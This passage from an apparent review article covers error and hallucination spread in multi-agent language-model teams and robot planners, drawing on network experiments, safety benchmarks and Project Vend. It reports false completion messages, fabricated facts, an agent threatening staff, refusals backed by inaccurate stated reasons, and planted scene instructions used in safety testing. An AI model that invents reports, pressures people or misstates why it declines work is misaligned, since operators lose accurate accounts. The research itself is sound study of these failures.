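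In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, a separate measure of agreement with the reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall because an agent can lower its hallucination score by removing content, whether or not it is true.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4% and "overcorrected" 3.8%, meaning it distorted or removed true claims. Deleting an error may not fix a robot's plan. If the agent removes the invented dishwasher from the plan, the knives may still stay on the counter.

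Revision alone does not explain the lower score. Judging from the reported averages, GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so each revision also came from a different model. A separate test ran the three models in all six possible orders. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when LLaMA came last, and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 came last.

GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first, so reading the other answers did improve its score, by about 0.09. That is a little more than half of the 0.15 improvement in the main result. When GPT-5.3 answered last, factual accuracy was 0.789 or 0.791, about the same as at the start of the main experiment. The lost accuracy may therefore come more from how LLaMA answers than from revision.

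The study also tested single agents. An agent that revised its own answer improved its hallucination score from about 0.42 to 0.371, but its accuracy fell slightly. An agent that could read retrieved documents improved on both measures. Its hallucination score was 0.352, and its accuracy of 0.815 was the highest of any method.

### How a claim spreads through a network

In *Collective Hallucination*, the agents answered at the same time instead of in turn. Two agents ran GPT-5.3, two ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two ran Qwen3.8-Max. In each round, every agent answered the question again after reading its neighbours' previous answers. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are both unsupported and incorrect, whereas the score in the chain study does not count false claims.

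Jamshidi models the probability that agent $i$ adopts claim $k$ from agent $j$ as

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\beta_1 c_{j,k} - \beta_2 D_{ij} + \beta_3 S_{ij}).$$

Here $c_{j,k}$ is agent $j$'s confidence in the claim, $D_{ij}$ is the disagreement between the two agents, and $S_{ij}$ is agent $j$'s influence due to its place in the network. The coefficients $\beta$ weight the terms, and the function $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. If all three coefficients are 2, the disagreement is 0.3 and the influence is 0.5, a claim stated with confidence 0.9 has a 90% chance of adoption, and one stated with confidence 0.4 has a 77% chance.

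The formula has no term for whether the claim is true, so a false claim spreads as easily as a true one stated with the same confidence. The formula is part of the experiment's design, not a finding about how language models persuade one another. In the published algorithm, it determines whether a neighbour's whole message enters an agent's prompt, and the language model then writes its own answer from that prompt.

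The reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics, estimates how many further adoptions each false claim causes:

$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_{ij}.$$

If each of six agents reads two neighbours and adopts their claims with probability 0.4, $\mathcal{R}_0$ is 0.8, and any false claim should eventually die out.

When $\mathcal{R}_0$ is below 1, every individual claim dies out, but the hallucination rate can still rise because agents make new errors in every round. If new errors add $e$ to the rate each round and a share $R$ of the old rate carries over, the rate settles at $e/(1-R)$. With $e$ at 2% and $R$ at 0.8, it climbs from 2% to 10%.

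### Planted claims and ordinary errors

The factor of 1.34 comes from runs in which an attacker planted false claims, a detail missing from the study's abstract. Without planted claims, the factor was 0.94 in one analysis and 1.00 in another, and fewer than 2% of claims were hallucinations. Ordinary errors therefore did not grow in this experiment. The factor passed 1 when planted claims made up about 5% of all claims and reached 1.24 at 10%.

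In the condition most like an accidental error, one of six agents introduced false claims in the first round. The hallucination rate reportedly rose by a factor of 1.28, but the study's round-by-round figures show a rise from 8.2% to 14.6%, a factor of 1.78. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

With planted claims, the average hallucination rate rose from 8.2% with one round of discussion to 16.1% with ten. Larger teams also did worse, with a factor of 1.18 for three agents and 1.61 for twelve.

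A team whose hallucination rate grows over the rounds can still have a lower average rate than one agent. The six agents averaged 11.8% over five rounds, compared with 13.1% for a single agent. If the team's rate rose steadily by 34%, it began near 10% and ended near 13.5%, so the team would have lost its initial advantage by the fifth round.

### Network shape and false consensus

Jamshidi compared three networks of six agents, again with planted claims. In a ring, each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours. In a fully connected network, every agent reads every other agent's messages. A scale-free network has a few hubs with many links, although with six agents it can have only one or two hubs.

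| Network | Hallucination rate | Amplification factor | Reproduction number | Amplification factor with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Fully connected | 12.6% | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Scale-free | 13.9% | 1.45 | 1.21 | 1.12 |

The reproduction number is an average over agents, so it can understate the effect of a hub. Suppose one hub exchanges messages with five agents that do not contact each other, and every adoption probability is 0.5. The reproduction number is then 0.83, which suggests that errors will die out. But an error at the hub reaches 2.5 agents on average, and each of them passes it back with probability 0.5. After two rounds, one error at the hub has become an average of 1.25 errors there. Jamshidi also gives a stricter test, which requires the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of adoption probabilities to be below 1. Here it is about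 1.12, so the test detects the growth.

A central planner is a hub of this kind. A ring slows errors, but it must also slow corrections and useful reports, which the simulated households needed to complete their tasks.

When an error spreads far enough, the team may settle on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines false consensus as occurring when the agents' overall adoption of a false claim rises above a set threshold and stays there for several consecutive rounds. The time requirement excludes errors that the agents soon correct.

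Jamshidi measures agreement by entropy, which is zero when all the agents give the same answer and rises as their answers diverge. Low entropy usually accompanied correct answers, although planted claims sometimes led all the agents to agree on a wrong one. Hallucination was most common at intermediate entropy, when only some of the agents agreed.

Agreement can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's probability estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident estimate without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence.

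### A defence based on outside checks

Jamshidi's defence has three parts. An external verifier checks each claim. An agent with a hallucination rate of $H$ receives a trust weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda H},$$

so with $\lambda = 5$, an agent that hallucinates in 20% of its claims has half the influence of one that never does. The system also disconnects any agent whose rate exceeds a threshold, which was 20% in the main tests.

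With planted claims, the full defence lowered the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. The amplification factor fell from 1.34 to 1.08 and the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81. The verifier alone cut the hallucination rate to 8.9%, trust weights alone to 9.7% and disconnection alone to 10.4%. A stricter threshold of 10% cut the hallucination rate further, to 6.1%, but disconnected almost two of the six agents on average and lowered accuracy to 84.1%.

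All three parts depend on the verifier, because the system uses its verdicts to estimate each agent's hallucination rate. When Jamshidi changed 30% of the verdicts at random, the hallucination rate rose to 11.9%, no better than without a defence. The unaltered verifier agreed with human judges on 92.7% of 1,000 sampled claims. The study seems to use the same kind of automated check to run the defence and to score it, which would make the defence look better than it is. In runs without planted claims, the hallucination rate was already low, and the defence reduced it from 1.8% to 1.2%.

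### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same computing budget and compared them on tasks such as financial research, web search and software repair. In an independent team, the agents do not communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator divides up the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

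Kim and colleagues estimated the trace-level factors of 17.2 and 4.4 from the text that the agents produced during each run, and they describe the factor as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It is not a ratio of failure rates, but that ratio can be calculated from the reported success rates. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, an independent team on 63.0%, and a centralized team on 53.7%. The independent team therefore failed about 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and the centralized team about 1.01 times as often.

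| System | Success rate | Trace-level factor | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The independent team failed 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. The decentralized team failed slightly less often than the centralized one, even though its trace-level factor was higher.

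It is also unclear what the factor of 17.2 multiplies. Independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent, and the study counted no coordination failures among them because their agents had nothing to coordinate.

The trace-level factor did not significantly predict performance after Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures, such as efficiency (p = 0.658). A higher factor was associated with lower performance on tasks that a single agent already handled well (p = 0.022), but this result was not significant after correction for the number of predictors. The analysis used one fixed value of the factor for each kind of team, so it could hardly have separated the factor's effect from that of the team's overall design.

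The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On financial research, which divides easily into separate parts, centralized teams failed 43% less often than a single agent. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks in which each step depends on the one before, they failed 66% more often. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralized team divided the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

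### A later test of central coordination

The best-supported result in Kim and colleagues' study is that adding agents tended to help when a single agent succeeded on fewer than about 45% of tasks and to hurt when it did better. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested this rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The centralized team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and an adviser on company policy.

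The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 percentage points. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, although reducing them was the main reason to have a separate adviser. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on computing, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the usual number of tokens.

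However, this team's coordinator could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders to change data. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this team than against central planning in general. The experiment did not measure the trace-level factors again, so it neither confirms nor refutes the figures of 17.2 and 4.4.

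*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) also found diminishing or negative returns as ordinary teams grew, which it attributes to agents reading too much of what the others write. Its own system kept improving up to 128 agents. In that system, agents publish findings in a shared store and cite the ones they use, and these citations helped identify the messages that contained real evidence.

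### Independent evidence and repetition

The studies reach different results partly because their agents gave each other different kinds of input. In the chains, each reviser was a different model that read finished answers with no planted errors. In the network, agents exchanged drafts for five rounds, so a planted claim could return to the agent that first passed it on. Kim and colleagues' agents could use tools to find new information, but coordination used part of their fixed budget.

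A message helps when it contains information the receiver lacks. A second copy of the same claim adds no evidence but can look like confirmation. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate this effect in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and measure how much each agent's input and output change. From these measurements, they estimate how strongly each agent responds to an error, then add up the effects along every path to the final answer.

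Suppose agent A sends a claim to B, which passes it to C, and 60% of any error survives each step. C's answer then contains 36% of A's error. If A also sends the claim directly to C, the direct path adds 60%, for a total of 96%. C now has two messages that agree, but both come from A.

Yu, Lu and colleagues tested the method on six ways of organising a team, including voting, debate and a chain. Its predictions of which conditions were most vulnerable had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical model. Seven of their ten question sets cover subjects from *Hallucination Cascade*, but their experiment tracked inserted errors, whereas that study tracked errors that models made on their own. Giving retrieved documents to the agent that the method identified as the weak point raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used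 16% more tokens.

Agents in a debate correct errors by criticising one another's answers, but they also read the same claims repeatedly. In Kim and colleagues' study, debating teams succeeded about as often overall as a single agent but took 3.6 times as many turns. They did better on web search (34.7% against 31.8%), where each agent could find different pages, and much worse on PlanCraft (33.2% against 56.8%). Earlier studies cited by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and Shi found that debate often does no better than self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen.

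Using different models did not guarantee independent evidence either. In Jamshidi's network, the hallucination rate was 14.8% with six copies of GPT-5.3, 10.4% with six copies of Qwen3.8-Max and 8.8% with six copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The mixed team's rate was 11.8%, close to the average of the three. Using only the best model therefore reduced errors more than mixing the models did.

### The MAST taxonomy of failures

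Amplification factors measure how much errors grow but don't identify what went wrong. To classify failures, researchers often use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The examples in the table's middle column come from *LumiMAS* (2025) and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which apply the taxonomy to other systems.

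| Category | Kinds of failure | In the flat with two robots |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements, repeating steps | A robot searches the same drawer again and again |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification | The kitchen robot does not mention that it found no dishwasher |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking a result incorrectly | The team stops while a knife is still on the counter |

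MAST has no separate category for hallucination. *LumiMAS* links hallucination to several kinds of failure, including drifting from the task and taking actions that do not match the agent's reasoning. Under MAST, a false completion report could count as stopping too early, incorrect checking or both. MAST is therefore more useful for finding where a process broke down than for counting false beliefs.

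A common failure is not always harmful. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, agents running Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so repetition may be part of searching. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures more finely, but it uses only runs that ended with a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same kinds of message appear in successful runs.

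Identifying the cause of a failure is also difficult. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that longer runs make it harder to trace a failure to the agent and step responsible. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models that do this tracing can disagree about the cause even when they receive the same outputs. Most diagnostic methods also leave out which agents could contact each other, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), although Jamshidi's results suggest that this matters.

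Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all of these failures, because some come from how designers organise the team. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this conclusion to argue for redundant agents that vote on each step, but voting is less effective when agents make the same errors.

### From messages to physical actions

Agents in a text experiment can check a false claim only against another message or a lookup, while robots can also check it against what they observe. A robot that opens the white cabinet can see that it is not a dishwasher, no matter how many teammates have said it is. Physical observation can therefore supply the independent evidence that helped in the text experiments, provided that no false report of completion stops the agents from looking and that their planners give more weight to observations than to messages.

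However, feedback from the environment does not make up for poor coordination. PlanCraft returned a result after every action, yet all four kinds of team did worse on it than a single agent.

The timing of a correction also matters more for robots. The text studies compare the first answer with the last, so a false claim that appears in round two and disappears by round five does not affect the amplification factor. But a robot may already have acted on it in round three. The improvement reported in *Hallucination Cascade* should carry over best to a team that finishes revising its plan before any robot moves. It is weaker evidence about a team whose members talk and act at the same time, because a correction may come after an action that cannot be undone.

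The customer-service tasks come closest to this problem, because their agents can change records as well as read them. Yang and Shi cite an analysis of an earlier version of these tasks, which found that each wrong action that changed a record cut the odds of success by more than 90%, while lookup errors had little effect. Similarly, a false report in a robot team usually wastes only a few steps if it sends a teammate to the wrong cabinet, but it can do far more harm if it leads the teammate to start a machine or throw something away.

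## Evidence from physical robots and agents in real operation

A robot can check a doubtful belief by looking again, but this helps only if the planner makes good use of what it observes. One experiment suggests that it may not. OpenAI's o1 model, directing a robot arm, solved a mechanical puzzle faster from camera images, which it often misread, than from an exact description of the puzzle's state.

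### A puzzle solved faster from worse observations

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) used a Lockbox, a wooden panel with two sliding bars and two rotating parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The robot has to move one target part, but the planner has to work out from successful and failed attempts which parts block which. At each step, the planner chose a part, the arm tried to move it, and the planner received a new observation. A trial failed if the target part had not moved within 20 steps.

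The planner received observations as colour images, colour images with depth, or text descriptions that gave the exact position of every part. It solved 8 of 10 trials with each type. The eighth success came by step 11 with colour images but only by step 15 with exact descriptions, and results with depth images mostly fell in between. Yet the planner misjudged the result of its last action least often with exact descriptions, in an average of 4.9% of steps, compared with 21.7% with colour images and 26.8% with depth images.

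In four of the ten trials with exact descriptions, the planner reported changes that contradicted the text it had just received. These errors are hallucinations in the strict sense, and poor vision cannot explain them.

Zenkri and Brock suggest that misreading images helped the planner break out of loops. When a part fails to move, the next image is the same as the last, and the planner tends to repeat a failed sequence of moves. If it misreads the image, the puzzle seems to have changed, and the planner may try something new.

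They tested this idea in simulation with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. The software gave the planner exact states but, with a set probability, reported the opposite of what its last action had done. With accurate reports, the planner solved 23.3% of 30 trials. When 40% of the reports were reversed, it solved roughly two-thirds, about 2.85 times as many. The success rate fell again when more reports were reversed. Loops, defined as a sequence of at least three moves that occurs twice in a trial, appeared in about 80% of trials with accurate reports and were least common when 40% of the reports were reversed.

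The simulation makes the explanation plausible for the physical robot but does not prove it, because it used a different model and showed only that loops and failures are correlated. The physical result is also fragile, because with ten trials per condition, the difference between 11 and 15 steps depends on the length of one run in each condition. Both models are now old, and a wrong move in this puzzle wastes a step but does no damage.

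A rule-based strategy modelled on human problem-solving received the exact state and solved every trial, reaching 80% success within nine steps. Accurate observations therefore still helped a system that could act on them, and the experiment gives no reason to degrade a robot's camera images. It shows that better sensors can reveal an error but cannot make the planner change its approach.

Newer models can also fail to correct their errors after feedback. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports tests with a real robot hand in which the model's own code for grasping a toy kept failing, even after the model had summarised its failures and a person had given it a hint. When the model followed grasp scripts written by people, the hand lifted the toy in every trial.

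### Dangerous errors on a tabletop

In the Lockbox, errors cost only time. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, measured how often a model that controls a robot arm creates a danger. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks for a physical arm, which cover five kinds of risk:

- The order itself is harmful, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water, and the robot should refuse.
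- The order is acceptable but the obvious plan is not, as when the direct route takes a cup of milk over a power strip.
- A hazard appears during the task. For example, a hand enters the basket towards which the arm is carrying a knife.
- The robot has to remember an earlier fact, such as the user's allergy to pears.
- A note or screen in the scene contains planted instructions. This is a deliberate attack, not an unintended error.

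A run counts as harmful if it causes damage or probably would have without intervention. Carrying milk over the power strip counts even if nothing spills. Zhu and colleagues did not separate actual from potential harm, so their results do not include a damage rate. The physical tests used safe props, including silicone knives and an empty phone case.

The table converts the reported rates into numbers of harmful runs, first without a safeguard and then with LEASH, the safeguard Zhu and colleagues designed. "Other errors" covers unsafe plans, sudden hazards and forgotten facts. The table leaves out one simulated run in which GPT-6.1 Sol followed a planted instruction.

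| Model | Setting and number of runs | Failed to refuse | Other errors | Failed to refuse, with LEASH | Other errors, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation, 276 | 10 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulation, 276 | 13 | 37 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation, 276 | 2 | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation, 276 | 72 | 97 | 18 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Physical arm, 13 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
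| GPT-6.1 Sol | Physical arm, 13 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Physical arm, 13 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Physical arm, 13 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Physical arm, 13 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Without the safeguard, 22 of the 65 physical runs were harmful. Only seven of those were failures to refuse, so a test of refusal alone would have missed the other 15. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in about 10% of runs with a harmful order, but in 35% of runs where the order was acceptable but the obvious plan was unsafe.

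The two kinds of error overlap, because a robot can refuse to put a phone in water only if its planner recognises the phone and the water. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal directly with a benchmark called RoboHarm. The most common pattern in failures on a real robot was a misidentified object.

Some of the harm had little to do with the models' beliefs or values. Grok 4.7 drove the arm into the tabletop and hit its wrist camera. GPT-6 Luna moved the arm so unpredictably in early trials that Zhu and colleagues kept it off the physical robot.

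### How much the safeguard helped

LEASH gives the planner 13 written safety rules and adds three checks by a fast decision model that outputs a score instead of text. The model rates the user's order before planning starts and each action before the arm carries it out. It also rates each gripper opening and each pour just before it happens, because these may be irreversible. If a score is too low, the software blocks the step. The task ends if an order is blocked, but the planner can propose another action if one is blocked.

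Every model caused less harm with the checks. On the physical arm, four of the five models caused no harm in 13 runs each, although a model that causes harm in 20% of runs would have about a 5% chance of causing none in 13. In simulation, the checks added less than 2% to the average run time of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the checks, because the planners without LEASH received no safety rules and Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules alone. Judging from their logs, the rules seem to have mattered a great deal. In simulation, the check on orders blocked only about half of the harmful ones, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. The same check was right about 81% of the time in simulation but only 67% to 73% on the physical arm, probably because the real camera images were worse.

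For those two planners, more than 99.9% of the actions that the checks approved were safe, mainly because the planners rarely proposed unsafe ones. The researchers could not tell how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, because the arm never carried them out. With the weaker GPT-6 Luna as planner, at least 25 unsafe actions passed the check.

A model can also have a low harm rate because it does not act. With LEASH, the four best models each completed 11 of the 13 physical tasks safely. They did not complete the other two, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing over a knife. Without LEASH, all four had declined both tasks without moving the arm, although GPT-6 Astra completed 30 of 36 similar runs in simulation.

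When Zhu and colleagues asked why the models had refused, they gave camera accuracy and calibration as reasons. But when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once with the same cameras. The stated reasons therefore do not explain the refusals, and an operator who believed them might have recalibrated cameras that worked well enough.

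### Deliveries that nobody confirmed

RoboRisk takes place on a single tabletop. Sending a robot around a building adds another source of error, because the planner must track where people are and what they have done. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. Six language models each directed a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms through six tasks related to delivering butter, with five runs per task. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs, while people steering the robot with the same tools averaged 95%. All six models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the failures illustrate how unsupported beliefs can appear in an office setting.

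In one task, the user had left the spot marked on the robot's map. The robot was supposed to notice and either ask where the user was or keep looking. No model did so in any of 30 runs. In another task, the robot had to wait until the user had taken the butter, and the models did this in only three of 30 runs. Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and ordered the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have replied. The available evidence showed only that the robot had arrived, not that anyone had taken the butter. In a team, such a message could serve as a false completion report and cause the other members to stop working on the delivery.

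Planners also steered the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels, and they often could not tell stairs from ramps. In another fall, the planner had correctly identified the stairs and was driving the robot closer to photograph them as a warning, but it misjudged the movement and sent the robot over the edge. An accident report that recorded only "fell down stairs" would not show whether the cause was a false belief or poor control.

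Successful runs can be just as hard to interpret because, as with the Lockbox, the success rate alone can conceal errors. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 60% of runs in a task that required it to plan a route in short stages, the best result of any model. Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because the models kept choosing targets in a straight line through walls and the failed attempts gradually moved the robot around the corner.

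### Invented facts in a working shop

Project Vend is a longer test in an ordinary workplace. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people filled the shelves. Its outputs affected real goods and money, although it was not a robot.

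Claudius acted directly on some of its hallucinations. Anthropic reports that, for a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The report gives no figure for any lost payments. The shop's largest loss came instead from poor judgement about real objects and prices, when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost.

Another fabrication grew over two days. Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that she did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person and promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blazer and tie. After employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

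Claudius then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. It told employees this story and went back to normal work. This further hallucination apparently ended the episode after accurate corrections from people had failed to, and Anthropic does not know why.

### A supervisor with the same blind spots

Anthropic's account of the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes an attempt to control such errors with a second agent. Newer Claude models ran the shop as the agent Claudius, and a supervising agent called Seymour Cash set targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items.

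However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which further reduced the shop's revenue. Some of these approvals may have been justified, but a supervisor that approves about eight of nine requests is a weak check. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite Cash.

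Anthropic describes no case in which Cash corrected an invented fact. In the two clearest mistakes, people stepped in:

- An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents supported the plan until another employee pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts.
- During a vote on a name for the supervising agent, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one option. Claudius believed this and went on to announce that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to reverse the decision.

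The agents lacked a legal fact in one case and believed a customer's false claim in the other, so neither mistake began as a hallucination, and employees were often trying to trick them. But both cases show that a supervising agent can help only if it has information or a way of checking that the first agent lacks. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of the same blind spots, which is the problem of correlated misses. The extra channel also gave the two agents a new way to drift from the task, and they sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

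Fixed procedures worked better than the supervisor. The instructions required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, so it relied on outside evidence instead of guessing. A third agent, which designed and ordered merchandise, also did better than the supervisor, partly because its job was clearly separate. These comparisons are informal. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and customers grew tired of asking for discounts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any single change.

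### Damage, injuries and missing cases

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* that they stopped physical tests of GPT-6 Astra after it repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable commands, some of which damaged hardware. Nobody was injured. The model controlled the arm directly, choosing target positions itself instead of selecting tested skills such as "pick up". Zhang and colleagues had the impression that it understood the tasks better than it carried them out, which would make poor motion control a more likely cause than hallucination. They call the surviving trials a selective sample, so the trials cannot be used to estimate a damage rate. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra knocked over nearby objects and drove robots to their joint limits.

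These accounts come from laboratories, where people watch the robot and can stop it, so they do not show how often robots in homes or factories injure someone because of a planner's error. Incident databases and news reports are likely to miss many such injuries, because someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the language model and make it public. Tracing it requires records from every stage of the control loop, which a company may not keep or release.

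False completion reports are especially easy to miss because people who believe a task is done have no reason to investigate. Near misses leave even less evidence. If a planner orders a robot to open a nonexistent dishwasher and the software rejects the command, there is no incident to report.

Case reports also exaggerate in the other direction, because an agent that promises to make deliveries in a blazer attracts more attention than one that orders too much stock. Neither kind of case comes with a count of the hours or tasks that went well, so a growing number of reports could reflect more errors or just more use. Use is growing, and Fortune (2026) describes later Andon Labs businesses, including a café and a shop, in which a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customers, while people still do the physical work.

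There is even less evidence for robot teams. The Lockbox study ran 30 physical trials, RoboRisk 143, Butter-Bench 180 with language models and RoboHarm 864. None of these 1,217 trials involved more than one robot. Some physical tests have used teams, such as Yu and colleagues' DynaHMRC trials and Wan and colleagues' coffee clean-up, but they produced few measurements. Project Vend had several agents in real operation, but none of them had a body. Almost everything known about how one robot's false report can damage another robot's work therefore comes from simulation.

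## Calibrated confidence and planners that ask for help

A planner can avoid many mistakes by asking a person before it acts, but it has to decide when to ask. Planners commonly skip this step and carry out the highest-scoring option, however narrow its lead. *Robots That Ask For Help*, a 2023 study by Ren, Dixit and colleagues from Princeton and Google DeepMind, gives an example in which a user tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The planner scores the plastic bowl at 0.44 and the metal bowl at 0.41. A small change in the prompt could reverse the ranking, and the robot would then put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

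One remedy is to let the robot act only when the planner's confidence is above a threshold, such as 80%. This fails if the confidence is miscalibrated. Suppose a planner assigns 90% confidence to a group of actions, of which only 60% are right. The robot carries out all of them, and four in every ten are wrong. Too little confidence is safer, but the robot then keeps asking for help with actions it would have got right.

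### Confidence over many steps

Recent measurements suggest that language-model agents are often most overconfident late in a task, when a warning would be most useful. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control through text, with up to 50 steps per run. At every step, the model gave its confidence in its next action and a forecast of whether the whole task would succeed. The gaps in the table are the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs still going.

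| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Gap in steps 1 to 10 | −11.7 points | +30.1 points |
| Gap in steps 41 to 50 | +42.0 points | +83.2 points |
| Confidence in the action at the first error | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| Success rate of runs with an error | 10.0% | 7.8% |

Part of the late gap arises because successful runs end early, so the runs that reach step 41 are mostly failures. The models should have allowed for this but did not. Lin and colleagues compared their forecasts with a formula that uses only the step number. Given one step from a successful run and one from a failed run, the formula rated the successful run higher about 76% of the time. Qwen's forecasts did so 53% of the time and Llama's 29%, which is worse than guessing.

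A step counted as an error if an expert program's route to the goal was longer after the step than before it. About 96% of Qwen's steps were correct. Its confidence in early actions averaged roughly 74%, so it was, if anything, more confident than usual at its first error. That error was often repairable. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the route later shrank back to its earlier length, but only a tenth of those runs succeeded. A first error was therefore often a sign that the run was in trouble, which could not be predicted from Qwen's stated confidence.

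On 300 questions that required several searches, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than the older Qwen2.5-32B (71.7% versus 65.7%) but less well calibrated. Its calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and actual success, was 0.248, about twice Qwen's 0.125. Gemini was overconfident at every step, while Qwen was underconfident early in its runs and overconfident late, which its average error does not show. When Lin and colleagues corrected Qwen's forecasts with a single adjustment for all steps, its calibration error fell to 0.028, but the overconfidence late in the runs barely changed.

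### Training an agent to forecast its own failure

An agent can learn better forecasts from its own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld by letting it attempt each task six times and then scoring the confidence it had stated at every step. The score is

$$1-(c-Y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that will succeed 30% of the time earns the highest average score by stating 30%, so exaggeration does not pay.

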